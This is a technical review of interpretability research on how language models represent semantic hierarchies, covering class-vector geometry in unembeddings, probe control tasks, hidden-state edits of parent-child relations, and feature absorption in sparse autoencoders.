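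The vectors for sibling classes form a simplex, which is a triangle for three classes and a tetrahedron for four. If the model can assign any combination of probabilities to mammals, birds and fish, their three vectors must form a triangle. If they lay on one line, moving along it could not make fish more likely while keeping the odds of mammals against birds fixed. The same reasoning extends to more classes. This is a weak condition, because three random points in a high-dimensional space almost always form a triangle too.

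### Tests on WordNet classes

To estimate a class vector, Park and colleagues start with the mean of the members' whitened vectors. They then give less weight to the directions in which the members differ from one another:

ℓ_w = (uᵀE[g_w]) u, where u is Cov(g_w)†E[g_w] scaled to length 1.

Here g_w is the vector of a random member and † marks a pseudo-inverse. The method is a variant of linear discriminant analysis. For example, if a class has mean (2, 2) and its members have a variance of 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second, dividing the mean by the variances gives (0.5, 2). So u points mostly along the second axis, where the members vary less, and the final class vector is about (0.59, 2.35). Park and colleagues also tried the plain mean, but words scattered more widely around their predicted scores.

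The classes came from WordNet's synsets, which are sets of synonyms. The list for each class included the words of all its descendants, along with plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms. Park and colleagues kept the 593 noun classes and 364 verb classes that had at least 50 words in Gemma 2B's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. They repeated the noun tests on Llama 3 8B and got largely the same results.

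The researchers first tested whether the class vectors exist. For each class, they estimated the vector from 70 per cent of the words and scored the other 30 per cent. In most classes, the held-out members scored close to 1 on average and random words close to 0. When they then shuffled the unembedding vectors among the tokens, so that each word had another word's vector, the held-out members scored close to 0.

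These scores are for held-out words, so they are good evidence that a single direction captures something the members of most classes share. The test may still be somewhat too easy. A random split can put variants of the same word on both sides, since "dog", "dogs" and "Dog" are separate tokens, and some of the success may come from this overlap. A stricter test would estimate the "animal" vector without any birds and then score the birds.

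A second test scaled the contrast between two broad classes to length 1 and added it to the hidden state. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the change in log odds for pairs of words.

| Contrast added | Effect on the same contrast | Narrower contrast | Effect on the narrower contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| Fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
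| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

A change of 5.13 multiplies the odds of an animal word against a plant word by about 170. The odds of a reptile word against a mammal word hardly change on average, as the theory predicts. But the theory predicts no change for any individual pair, and the changes vary across pairs with a standard deviation that corresponds to a factor of 3.4 in the odds.

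Park and colleagues present this as an intervention, but it doesn't test whether the model uses the class in its own processing. The model's last step is a dot product, so adding ℓ changes the log odds of y₁ over y₀ by ℓ · (g(y₁) − g(y₀)), regardless of the text. One can calculate this change from the unembedding vectors without running the model.

Park and colleagues measured the cosine between each parent vector and its child's refinement. It was close to 0 for the noun and verb classes in Gemma and for the noun classes in Llama. In Gemma, the cosine was not close to 0 when they used ordinary angles without whitening.

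### Invented classes with the same right angles

A cosine close to 0 is not surprising, because Gemma 2B's vectors have 2,048 dimensions. Two random vectors with that many dimensions have a cosine of 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1/√2,048, or about 0.02. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that high dimensionality and whitening together explain the right angles and the simplexes. They applied the method of Park and colleagues to words for emotions and to five nonsense categories, each a list of roughly a hundred unrelated objects. They also applied it to animal words with random, untrained unembedding vectors. In each case, the plots looked much like the original plots for animals.

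Park and colleagues drew the original plots from lists of animals and plants that they generated with ChatGPT and checked by hand, because WordNet's divisions of "animal" include unintuitive ones such as "chordate" and "aquatic vertebrate". They estimated the class vectors from the same words that the plots display, and a nonsense class also looks well separated under those conditions.

Golechha and colleagues also describe a case that can be checked by hand. Imagine a vocabulary of six tokens, a to f, whose whitened vectors all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Put a, b and c into one invented class and d, e and f into another, and treat each token as a subclass of its own. If the vector for the first class is the mean of its members, then

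(a + b + c)/3 · (a − (a + b + c)/3) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0.

The first 1/3 is the class mean's product with a, and the second is the mean's squared length. The mean even has the length that Park's definition requires, because its product with each member equals its squared length and its product with d, e and f is 0.

The theorem holds for every nested grouping, whether or not the groups are meaningful. If a class has N such tokens, the mean of any n of them has an inner product of 1/N with the class mean, equal to the squared length of the class mean.

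Golechha and colleagues use the sum a + b + c instead of the mean, and this relation fails for the sum. The product is 1 − 3 = −2, because the sum is three times as long as the mean and the theorem depends on length. The right angles that involve only the contrast a − b hold for both the sum and the mean. Replacing the sum with the mean repairs the example, so the slip doesn't affect their conclusion.

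Gemma 2B has about 125 tokens per dimension, so its token vectors can't all be orthogonal. But most pairs of random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal, which is enough for the theorem to hold approximately. Park and colleagues derive the same result for random vectors in an appendix, so the two groups agree on the math.

Golechha and colleagues expected words for joy to have negative positions along the sadness vector, since joy is the opposite of sadness, but the words were spread around zero. The theory, however, predicts zero for every word outside the class, so "joy" should have the same position along the "sadness" vector as "table". The theory represents the opposition by the difference ℓ_joy − ℓ_sadness.

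One of the emotion plots also had a label saying that ℓ_sadness is orthogonal to ℓ_sadness − ℓ_joy, although nobody had estimated a joy vector for it. Park's side replied by estimating both vectors from the critics' word lists. The cosine between ℓ_sadness and ℓ_sadness − ℓ_joy was 0.68, whereas orthogonal vectors have a cosine of 0. The cosine between sadness and joy was 0.22, and a positive value isn't odd for opposites that are both emotions. It does leave the critics' practical concern that subtracting the sadness vector from a hidden state is not a way to make the model produce joyful words.

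### Random parents, shuffled words and separate samples

In the published paper, Park and colleagues added controls in response to the criticism. The table shows the typical cosine between the parent vector and the child's refinement.

| Vectors | All words used for both classes | A separate 70% sample for each class |
|---|---|---|
| Real vectors, true parent | Close to 0 | Close to 0 |
| Shuffled vectors, true parent | Close to 0 | About −0.2 |
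| Real vectors, random parent | Far from 0 | Far from 0 |

The random parents don't show that the right angles are more than a product of high dimensionality, which was their purpose. If a child c and an unrelated class r are nearly orthogonal, then r · (c − r) is about −‖r‖², because the subtraction puts r into the difference. If c and r also have the same length, the cosine between r and c − r is about −0.71. Random parents should therefore fail to produce right angles in any space where unrelated vectors are nearly orthogonal. The control shows that parent and child must be related in some way, and sharing tokens is one way.

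Shuffling the vectors tests this, because it makes "mammal" a random set of vectors and "animal" a larger random set that contains it. The right angles remain when all the words are used, so the critics are right, up to this point, that set inclusion is enough to produce them, as in the six-token case.

Park and colleagues drew 70 per cent of the words independently for each class, so the child's sample was no longer a subset of the parent's. This weakens the effect of set inclusion but does not remove it, because on average 70 per cent of the words in the child's sample also appear in the parent's. The cosine for the shuffled vectors then moved to about −0.2, roughly nine times the standard deviation for two random vectors, while the cosine for the real vectors stayed close to 0.

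The arithmetic of random vectors explains this shift. Suppose the parent has N words, each with a vector of squared length d, and the class vectors are sample means. The parent's mean now has a squared length of d/(0.7N), because it averages only 0.7N words, but its expected product with the child's mean is still d/N. The product minus the squared length is therefore −0.43d/N. The cosine is −0.24 if the child has half as many words as the parent, and −0.14 if it has a fifth as many.

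The cosines for real classes hardly change because the mean of a real class contains a component that its members share, and any large sample recovers it. The mean also contains the peculiarities of the sampled words, which are all that the mean of a random list contains. The result is semantic in a broad sense, since it depends on which words have which vectors. But it shows only that class members share a component, which the held-out words had already shown.

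It is weaker evidence about the right angle itself. If class vectors are means and the subclasses together make up the whole class, the right angle holds on average for any vectors. Suppose 60 per cent of animal words are mammals and 40 per cent are birds. If mammals score 1.1 on the animal vector, birds must score 0.85, because the overall average is 1. A test can only show whether the two scores are close, so that birds count as animals about as much as mammals do.

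### The similarity of sibling classes

Sibling classes provide clearer evidence of semantic structure. Park and colleagues computed the cosine between every pair of class vectors and compared the results with distances in WordNet. Siblings such as "bird" and "mammal" had similar vectors. After shuffling, parents and children still resembled each other because of the words they share, but siblings were nearly orthogonal. Since "bird" and "mammal" have few if any words in common, shared words can't explain the similarity of their unshuffled vectors.

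This similarity doesn't follow from both vectors containing the animal vector, though Park and colleagues treat it as a prediction of their theory for that reason. In the six-token case, a and b both contain the class mean but are at right angles. Their refinements, (2a − b − c)/3 and (2b − a − c)/3, have a product of −1/3, which exactly cancels the contribution of the shared mean.

In a whitened space, the exact theory implies that the bird and mammal vectors should be almost orthogonal rather than similar. The inner product of two class vectors equals the average, over the vocabulary, of each word's inner product with the first vector times its inner product with the second. In the theory, a word has a non-zero inner product with both vectors only if it belongs to both classes. The vectors are similar in Gemma, so some words must have positive inner products with both without belonging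 to both classes, as "cat" would if its inner product with the bird vector were somewhat above zero. The similarity that reflects the semantic tree therefore comes from real words' departures from the exact theory.

Whitening also matters less for the tree than for the right angles. The right angles disappeared without whitening, but Nava and Wyart report similar conclusions about Gemma's vectors with and without it.

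### Right angles from word counts

Even if the pattern depends on what words mean, the model may have no mechanism specifically for hierarchies. Park and colleagues derive the right angles from the requirement that a class vector, such as the one for animals, should make animals more likely without favouring one kind. Nava and Wyart asked whether the same right angles appear in vectors that were never part of a language model.

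They used the curve they had fitted to Wikipedia to construct word vectors whose inner products depend only on the number of steps between two words in the tree. They then estimated class vectors from separate 70 per cent samples, as Park and colleagues had done. The cosine between a parent and its child's refinement was close to 0, as in Gemma, but far from 0 when they assigned parents at random.

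The right angles in these constructed vectors are only approximate, even though the vectors contain no noise. In the seven-word organism tree, the animal vector is the mean of the vectors for "animal", "bird" and "fish". Using inner products from the fitted curve, its squared length is 0.947 and its inner product with "bird" is 0.902. The cosine between the animal vector and the refinement for "bird" is −0.04. If we make the plant class the parent of "bird" instead, the cosine is −0.56.

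The cosine is near zero in this small example mostly because of set inclusion, since "bird" is one of the three words in the mean. It would be exactly 0 if all different words had inner products of zero. The co-occurrence vectors differ from the six orthogonal tokens in how they represent siblings. "Bird" and "fish" have a cosine of 0.08, compared with 0.007 for "bird" and "flower".

Nava and Wyart conclude that the right angles among the output vectors need not be evidence of a mechanism specific to hierarchies. This seems correct, although the comparison has two weaknesses. First, the constructed vectors are built from distances in WordNet, which already contain the tree. The evidence that ordinary text contains such a tree comes from a separate finding, that words co-occur less often in Wikipedia as the distance between them in the tree grows. Second, their control used random parents,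 which fail for arithmetical reasons, and shuffled vectors would have been more informative. The result leaves open whether Gemma has a mechanism for hierarchies, but it shows that the right angles are not evidence for one.

Such a mechanism, if it exists, would operate in the layers before the output. Whitening the unembedding vectors gives a way to measure angles only at the final layer, and Park and colleagues leave the geometry of the internal layers as an open question. Their method also requires concepts that correspond to single tokens, so it can't represent the fact that Babe Ruth was a baseball player. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out this limitation and studies the intermediate layers instead.

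## Probing and editing the hidden layers of language models

If a language model uses a class before it chooses a word, it must do so in the hidden layers, where a word's vector changes from layer to layer and depends on the rest of the text. Researchers train probes to read a word's class from these layers, and they edit the activations to see whether the model's answer changes. Probing is easier to get wrong than editing, because a linear probe can learn even an arbitrary grouping, such as canary with oak, so its accuracy has to be compared with a baseline.

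### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang proposed such a comparison in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model that gives a word a different vector in each sentence. For the control task, they randomly assigned each distinct word one of the 45 part-of-speech tags and used that tag wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might be tagged as a preposition. A probe can learn the control task only by identifying each word and memorising its tag.

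The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

| Probe | Activations | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | ELMo, first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear | ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained layers | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

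The probe with a hidden layer gained 0.1 points on the real task, but it could also memorise nearly all the random tags, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points.

The last row is a different kind of control. Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's basic word vectors through layers with random weights, which had learned nothing about context. A probe on these layers was almost as accurate as one on the trained layers. Most of the accuracy therefore comes from word identity, since many words nearly always have the same part of speech. But selectivity is 10.8 points higher for ELMo's second layer than for the untrained one because word identity is harder to read from the second layer, which suggests that the probe relies more on something the layer learned.

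*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the selectivity score because its control task doesn't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it only one tag, so the best possible model just memorises each word's tag and guesses the most common tag for unfamiliar words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity ranked methods wrongly. Its method, which prompts the model for the property instead of training a classifier on activations, scored 74.5 per cent on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. It therefore looked like the least selective method in the comparison, although another test had shown the opposite. Success on random tags doesn't come entirely from the probe, because the activations contain the word's identity.

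*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. Labels that follow a simple rule take fewer bits than labels the probe has to memorise. Selectivity is still the more familiar check, and the interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes a high score to mean that the representation encodes the property. That conclusion is too strong when the property is a broad class.

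### Holding out whole branches

Suppose a probe learns "animal" from words for birds, fish, insects and mammals, and "not an animal" from words for flowers, trees, tools and vehicles. We then test it on new words from the same eight groups. The control task gives each word a random label, which the probe can't predict for new words, so control accuracy falls to chance and selectivity is high. But the layer might have eight unrelated directions, one per group, and nothing that the four animal groups share. The probe would still classify the new words correctly, because it would have learned the list "bird or fish or insect or mammal".

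A better control keeps the eight groups intact and shuffles which four count as "animals". There are 34 other ways to split eight groups into two sets of four. If the probe learns a mixed set, such as birds, trees, tools and fish, just as well, its success with the real animal groups isn't evidence that the layer represents animals as a category.

The most direct test is to leave out a whole branch. We train the probe without any birds and then ask it about sparrows and eagles. If the groups have unrelated directions, the birds fall on either side of the boundary by luck. If all animals share a component, the birds fall on the animal side. One branch could come out right by accident, so the test needs repeating with each group in turn. (Eight coin tosses all come out right once in 256 tries.)

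| Control | Explanation it tests | Explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random label for each word | The probe memorised single words | The probe learned a list of groups |
| Same groups, shuffled between the classes | Any list of groups is equally easy to learn | The real list is easier for some other reason, such as word frequency |
| Untrained network | The input and the architecture are enough | Training taught the network something that only accompanies the class |
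| Whole branch left out | The probe learned a list of groups | The probe found a property that accompanies the class, such as being alive |

A control is most useful when it targets a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's chain of reasoning will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffled the success labels only among states at the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis beat it. Similarly, if animal words happened to be more frequent than the others, a control for an "animal" probe could shuffle the labels only among words of similar frequency.

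Simple word vectors are another useful baseline. Nava and Wyart point out that linear maps can predict broader terms from narrower ones both in the hidden layers of language models and in skip-gram vectors, a type of word2vec. A successful map in a hidden layer is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the model's layers contributed anything beyond word co-occurrence.

### Recovering distances in WordNet

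Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, tried to recover the whole noun hierarchy of WordNet at once. Their probe is a matrix B that projects activations into 200 dimensions. They fitted it so that the squared distance between two words,

‖(h_i − h_j)B‖²,

comes close to the number of WordNet links between them. Here h_i and h_j are the activations for the two words.

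Squared distances can, in principle, match distances in a tree exactly. If each link is a vector of length 1 at a right angle to all the others, then by Pythagoras the squared distance between two words equals the number of links between them. Salmon and canary are four links apart (through fish, animal and bird), so their squared distance is 4. This takes n − 1 dimensions for a tree of n words. The dataset had 35,352 noun entries, so 200 dimensions could only approximate the tree.

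On held-out words, the rank correlation between the probe's distances and WordNet's reached 0.41 in the best layer of Llama 2 13B, 0.29 in Pythia 1.4B and 0.10 in a speech model, wav2vec 2.0. A correlation of 0.41 accounts for about 17 per cent of the variation in the ranks. In Llama 2 13B, the same method reached 0.82 for the grammatical structure of sentences, though a sentence's tree is far smaller than WordNet's. Scores peaked in the middle layers, so the hierarchy is easier to recover there than from the model's input vectors.

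The results for the speech models show why controls matter. Models trained on music, environmental sounds or French scored about as well as models trained on English speech, even though they can't have learned what English nouns mean. Orhan and colleagues suggest that the probe used sound, because names that are close in WordNet, such as "dog" and "hunting dog", can also share a syllable. The text models scored much higher, but the probe may have used a similar cue, the shared word "dog". Testing only pairs of names with no word in common would remove this cue.

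A probe with only two dimensions positioned the largest categories well, but recovering the exact links took more dimensions. This fits the theory that broad splits dominate the variation among words. Saxe's linear theory also predicts that semantic categories emerge one after another during training, but Orhan and colleagues didn't see this. A distance probe may not detect the order well, but the result is still evidence against a simple extension of the theory to language models.

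The researchers also doubt that exact distances in the hierarchy are the right measure, because the exact number of links between "dog" and "river" is of little use to a model, while the distance between "dog" and "cat" matters more. A second probe, fitted to the shape of the hierarchy instead of its exact distances, did better on measures of that shape. Neither probe tests whether the models use the structure.

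### A map from child to parent

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, combine a probe with an intervention. They study one step of a hierarchy at a time, such as from Osaka to Japan or from Japan to Eastern Asia. Their data cover five domains, and the names can be several tokens long. For each domain and each depth, they do the following:

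1. They take the hidden state at the last token of the child's name, in layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers. They call this s. The parent's representation, o, is the average over the tokens of the parent's name in layer 21.
2. They approximate the model's own computation between the two by a linear map, o ≈ Ws + b. The matrix W is the average, over eight examples, of the model's derivatives: how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly.
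3. They invert the map to get from a parent back to the kind of child that would produce it. For "Japan", they compute W†(o − b), where W† is a low-rank inverse, average the result over the examples with that parent, and scale it to length 1. This is the class vector for "part of Japan".
4. To classify a new child, they choose the parent whose class vector has the largest product with the child's hidden state.

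The inverse has to be low-rank because an ordinary inverse magnifies noise. Suppose W multiplies one direction by 2 and another by 0.01, and o − b is (2, 0.05). The full inverse gives (1, 5), which lies mostly along a direction that hardly affects the parent. A low-rank inverse that keeps only the first direction gives (1, 0).

The researchers first gave each model a multiple-choice question about every item and kept only the items it answered correctly. For Llama 3.1 8B, they kept about 90 per cent of the lowest-level locations but only 44 per cent of the research topics. The filter makes sense for studying how a model represents what it knows, but it means that the accuracies below do not measure how often the model knows the answer.

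They also held out whole branches. For locations, they learned the maps from Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa, so a map that had only memorised European countries would be useless for Osaka. This is stricter than holding out single cities, but it differs from the test with the birds. The vector for "Japan" comes from the hidden state of the word "Japan", passed back through a map learned from other continents. The split therefore tests whether the relation between children and parents generalises, not whether a vector for "animal" built without birds would also apply to birds.

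### Accuracy and intervention success

For the intervention, Sakata and colleagues edit the hidden state h at the last token of the child's name, in every layer:

h ← h + β‖h‖(v_new − v_old).

The vectors v_old and v_new represent the true parent and the target parent, and β sets the size of the edit relative to the length of h. To move Paris from France to Germany, the edit subtracts the "part of France" vector and adds the "part of Germany" vector. It succeeds if the model then gives "Germany" a higher probability than "France".

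The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B as proportions, averaged over depths. "Average" uses the mean hidden state of a parent's children as the class vector. "SVM" is a linear classifier, which had the advantage of seeing some of the test data in training.

| Domain | Accuracy: average | SVM | Linear map | Successful edits: average | SVM | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
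| Research topics | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Persons | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Organizations | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Organisms | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.57 |

The linear map beats both alternatives in every domain, but these are other ways of finding a class vector, not controls in Hewitt and Liang's sense. Tests on an untrained copy of Llama, or on a hierarchy with its branches shuffled, would show how much of the accuracy an untrained network or an arbitrary grouping could produce. The figures may also be somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the layers and the rank for their high values on these same two scores.

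The probe has a separate map for each depth of the hierarchy, so its predictions for the same item can contradict each other. It placed the city of Leping in India instead of China, but correctly predicted Eastern Asia as the region and Asia as the continent. It correctly assigned the dolphin to Cetacea, the order of whales and dolphins, but put it among the fish at the next level.

### Subspaces and domains

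Both scores were highest when the inverse kept about 150 to 250 of the roughly 3,000 to 5,000 dimensions in the models' hidden states. The map has to distinguish all the parents at one depth, and there may be more than a hundred of them, so this result doesn't mean that a single class needs 150 dimensions.

The subspaces differ between domains. When Sakata and colleagues learned a map in one domain and applied it in another, decoding accuracy often stayed fairly high. Edits using the transferred map worked much less well, and for some pairs of domains they almost never succeeded. A direction that decodes a class can therefore be useless for changing the model's answer. The result is also evidence against a single, general-purpose direction for moving from a thing to its class.

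The domains differ in their relations as well as their subject matter. Osaka is part of Japan, not a kind of Japan. Babe Ruth is an individual with an occupation, and Toyota is an individual company. Only the organisms form a taxonomy at every step, as in canary-bird-animal. Poor transfer from locations to organisms could come from the change of relation ("part of" to "is a"), the change of subject, or both. Testing transfer between two taxonomies, such as animals and tools, would separate these possibilities.

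In each domain, the class vectors group first by branch, such as Africa or Asia, and then by depth within the branch. To compare these arrangements, the researchers placed a ball around every vector, let the balls grow, and recorded on a diagram when clusters merged and loops appeared or closed. The diagrams for two hierarchical domains were typically 0.3 to 2.5 apart, while those for a hierarchical domain and ordinary nouns from other texts were about 4.3 apart.

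### Where the edits mostly fail

The edits work much better in some models and domains than in others. The next table gives the proportion of successful edits on only the items that all four models answered correctly, so the figures for Llama 3.1 8B differ from those above.

| Model | Locations | Research topics | Persons | Organizations | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
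| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.12 |

In Qwen3 14B, the class vectors for organisms identified the right parent 80 per cent of the time, but only 12 per cent of the edits succeeded. Sakata and colleagues suggest that the representations behind this model's answers may not be linear.

These results come from a multiple-choice prompt that lists the possible parents, and this prompt is at least part of the explanation. When the researchers instead used plain sentences ending in "is a" or "is part of", the success rate for research topics in Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.35 to 0.57 on that model's own test items. In Qwen3 14B, the lowest rate for any domain rose from 0.12 to 0.38. A model may therefore use the class vector in other contexts even if an edit fails on a multiple-choice question,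 which it may answer in some other way, such as by comparing the item with the listed options.

### What a successful edit shows

If an edit changes the model's answer for Paris from France to Germany, the answer depends on something along the edited direction. This is better evidence that the model uses that direction than any probe can give. But the "part of Germany" vector comes from hidden states for the word "Germany", so the edit might only make that word more likely. To find out whether the model now treats Paris as a German city, we could ask it a question whose answer follows from the country, such as which language people speak there.

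The edit also doesn't show that the model reaches "Europe" through the country, because it could have learned directly that Paris is in Europe. Swapping France for Germany can't distinguish the two routes, since both countries are in Europe. Swapping France for Japan and asking for the continent would be more informative. If the answer stayed "Europe", the model probably wouldn't be relying on the edited country information.

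An answer of "Asia" would be harder to interpret, because the edit could change the continent directly. The class vectors group by continent, so the vector for Japan probably contains a component common to Asian countries. Testing for this would require removing that component from the edit and checking whether the answer still changed. Editing one layer at a time, rather than every layer at once as here, would also help, because a model that infers the continent from the country has to identify the country first.

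A single class vector may also be too simple to describe what the model does. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, measured how the hidden states of about 1,000 words move when the prompt changes. One change was from "Thinking of the following concept" to "Thinking of the conceptual category of", followed by the word. Each word's hidden state moved in its own direction and by its own amount, so one vector could not fully describe the change. Across the models and layers they examined, the main direction of variation accounted for only 7 to 15 per cent of the variance in these movements.

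Still, the pattern of movements in one model helped to predict how held-out words would move in another, so the movements were not random. The positions of words relative to one another were also more alike between language models than between language models and static vectors such as word2vec, so the simple word co-occurrence that static vectors capture doesn't explain everything the models share. Hu and colleagues did not test whether the shared arrangement is hierarchical, but their result suggests that adding the same "animal" vector to every word, in every context, only approximates how a model represents the class.

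## Parent and child features in sparse autoencoders

A probe starts from a class that the researcher has chosen. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), the tool that Hill and colleagues used to split concepts, learns a dictionary of features from the activations alone. If a language model has one feature for dogs and another for corgis, both should appear in the dictionary. In practice, the broader feature often fails to activate on some of the examples it should cover, or is missing from the dictionary, largely because of the SAE training objective.

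### Reconstruction, sparsity and the price of a parent

An SAE turns an activation vector x into a list of feature activations f, and turns that list back into an approximation x̂:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

The first step, the encoder, determines when each feature fires. In the second step, the decoder, every feature has a vector of its own, which it adds to the reconstruction in proportion to its activation. Training minimises

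‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sparsity cost).

The sparsity penalty can be the number of active features, but counts are awkward to optimise, so many SAEs use the sum of the activations instead. TopK SAEs drop this penalty and keep only the k largest activations. Because k is fixed, a feature that fires unnecessarily takes the place of another that could have reduced the reconstruction error.

Suppose a network represents "dog" by a direction d and what distinguishes corgis from other dogs by a direction c, both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. It then represents a corgi as d + c and any other dog as d. Suppose also that a quarter of all inputs are dogs, including 5 per cent that are corgis. Two dictionaries can reconstruct every input perfectly.

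| Decoder vectors | Active on a corgi | Active on another dog | Average number active per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| d and c | Both | d | 0.30 |
| d and d + c | d + c only | d | 0.25 |

The second dictionary has a lower sparsity penalty, including when the penalty is the sum of the activations. With decoder vectors scaled to length 1, that sum for a corgi is 2 in the first dictionary and 1.41 in the second. The second dictionary still has a "dog" feature with exactly the right decoder vector, but this feature never activates on a corgi.

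### Splitting and absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this failure absorption in *A is for Absorption*. They trained an SAE on four artificial features with the firing rates above, and it learned the second dictionary. They also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this setting. When all four features fired independently, the SAE recovered each of them.

Absorption differs from feature splitting, which Bricken and colleagues described in 2023. In splitting, a single feature in a small SAE is replaced by several narrower ones in a larger SAE, as when "math" becomes "algebra" and "geometry". One SAE for the language model Gemma 2 2B had separate features for words starting with a capital L and with a small l. Splitting is fairly harmless, since a researcher can find both features and combine them. In absorption, the parent feature seems intact but fails to fire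 on some members, because a child feature represents the parent's direction in its place.

First letters make a convenient test because it is clear which words begin with S. In one Gemma SAE, feature 6510 seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not activate on "short", while feature 1085 did. Feature 1085's decoder vector was only about a fifth as aligned with a linear probe for "starts with S" as feature 6510's, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much along the probe direction.

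Chanin and colleagues then asked Gemma for the first letter of "short" while they switched off one SAE feature at a time. Switching off feature 1085 had by far the largest effect on the answer. After they removed the probe's direction from 1085's decoder vector, switching it off had no significant effect. Gemma therefore represented "short" as a word starting with S and used that information, although the SAE's feature for S was inactive. Researchers who inspect single units look at the pictures or examples that activate a feature most, and these would not have revealed that the S feature was inactive on "short".

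To measure absorption more widely, Chanin and colleagues identified words that the probe classified correctly but on which none of the SAE's features for that letter fired. They counted a word as absorbed if one other feature, aligned with the probe, affected the answer clearly more than the rest did. This measure is conservative because it misses cases in which several features share the parent's role or the parent fires weakly. They still found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs, and no SAE matched the linear probes at classifying first letters.

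### When one parent is cheaper than several children

The opposite loss is also possible, with an SAE keeping "fruit" and dropping "apple", "banana" and "pear". Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when this becomes cheaper. In their model, the parent has a direction v of length 1, and each child is v + αr, where r is the child's own direction, also of length 1 and at right angles to v and to the other children's. The number α sets how much the children differ. When k children are active at once, the activation is

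x = kv + α(r₁ + … + r_k).

An SAE with a feature for each child reconstructs x exactly, at a sparsity cost of λk. An SAE with only the parent feature pays λ once, but it loses all the differences between the children, which adds an error of α²k. The parent alone is cheaper when α²k + λ is less than λk, so the boundary between the two is

λ = α²k/(k − 1).

For three active children and α = 0.5, the boundary is 0.25 × 3/2 = 0.375.

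| λ | Three child features, 3λ | Parent feature alone, 0.75 + λ | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.95 | Children |
| 0.375 | 1.125 | 1.125 | Neither |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.25 | Parent |

Above the boundary, the children merge into the parent feature, which Zhang and colleagues call absorption. Below it, each child feature contains the parent's direction v, and "fruit" has no feature of its own. This is closer to what Chanin and colleagues call absorption, where a child feature takes over the parent's role. A report that an SAE "reduces absorption" can therefore mean either that it loses fewer child features or that it loses fewer parent features.

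Most people would want one feature for fruit and one for what distinguishes each kind of fruit. This arrangement needs k + 1 active features for an exact reconstruction, so its loss is always λ higher than that of the child features. Even if some of its features stay off, its loss is never lower than that of both alternatives.

The boundary also applies only when at least two children are active together. If k is 1, the loss is λ with the child feature and λ + α² with the parent, so the child feature always gives the lower loss. A passage about a fruit salad may activate several kinds of fruit at once, but a photograph of a corgi usually contains one breed. For classes whose members rarely occur together, the theory predicts that the autoencoder will drop the parent feature.

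### Families of words in Pythia

Zhang and colleagues first checked the boundary on artificial data. The two costs, calculated directly, agreed with the formula in all 30 settings, which mostly confirms the algebra. Training TopK SAEs on such data was a better test, and they switched near the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, each with 16 children, the SAEs kept a parent feature alongside features for the children's differences.

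The researchers then used published SAEs for Pythia-160m, a small language model, and families of nouns from WordNet. For each family, they estimated the boundary from the number of children and how widely their activations spread. They also measured the gap between how closely the SAE's decoder vectors matched the family's common direction and how closely they matched the children on average, subtracting the second from the first. A family with a low boundary should favour its parent, so the theory predicts a negative correlation between boundary and gap. The correlations below control for family size.

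| Layer | 50 families used to choose the measure | Held-out families |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.681 | −0.605 (75 families) |
| 11 | −0.933 | −0.914 (41 families) |

In a further control, the researchers replaced each family's children with children from other families. None of 500 such regroupings gave a correlation as strong as the real held-out families, so the result depends on real families and is not just a by-product of how the gap and the spread are calculated. However, the regroupings did not match the words for frequency or similar spelling, so either could still contribute.

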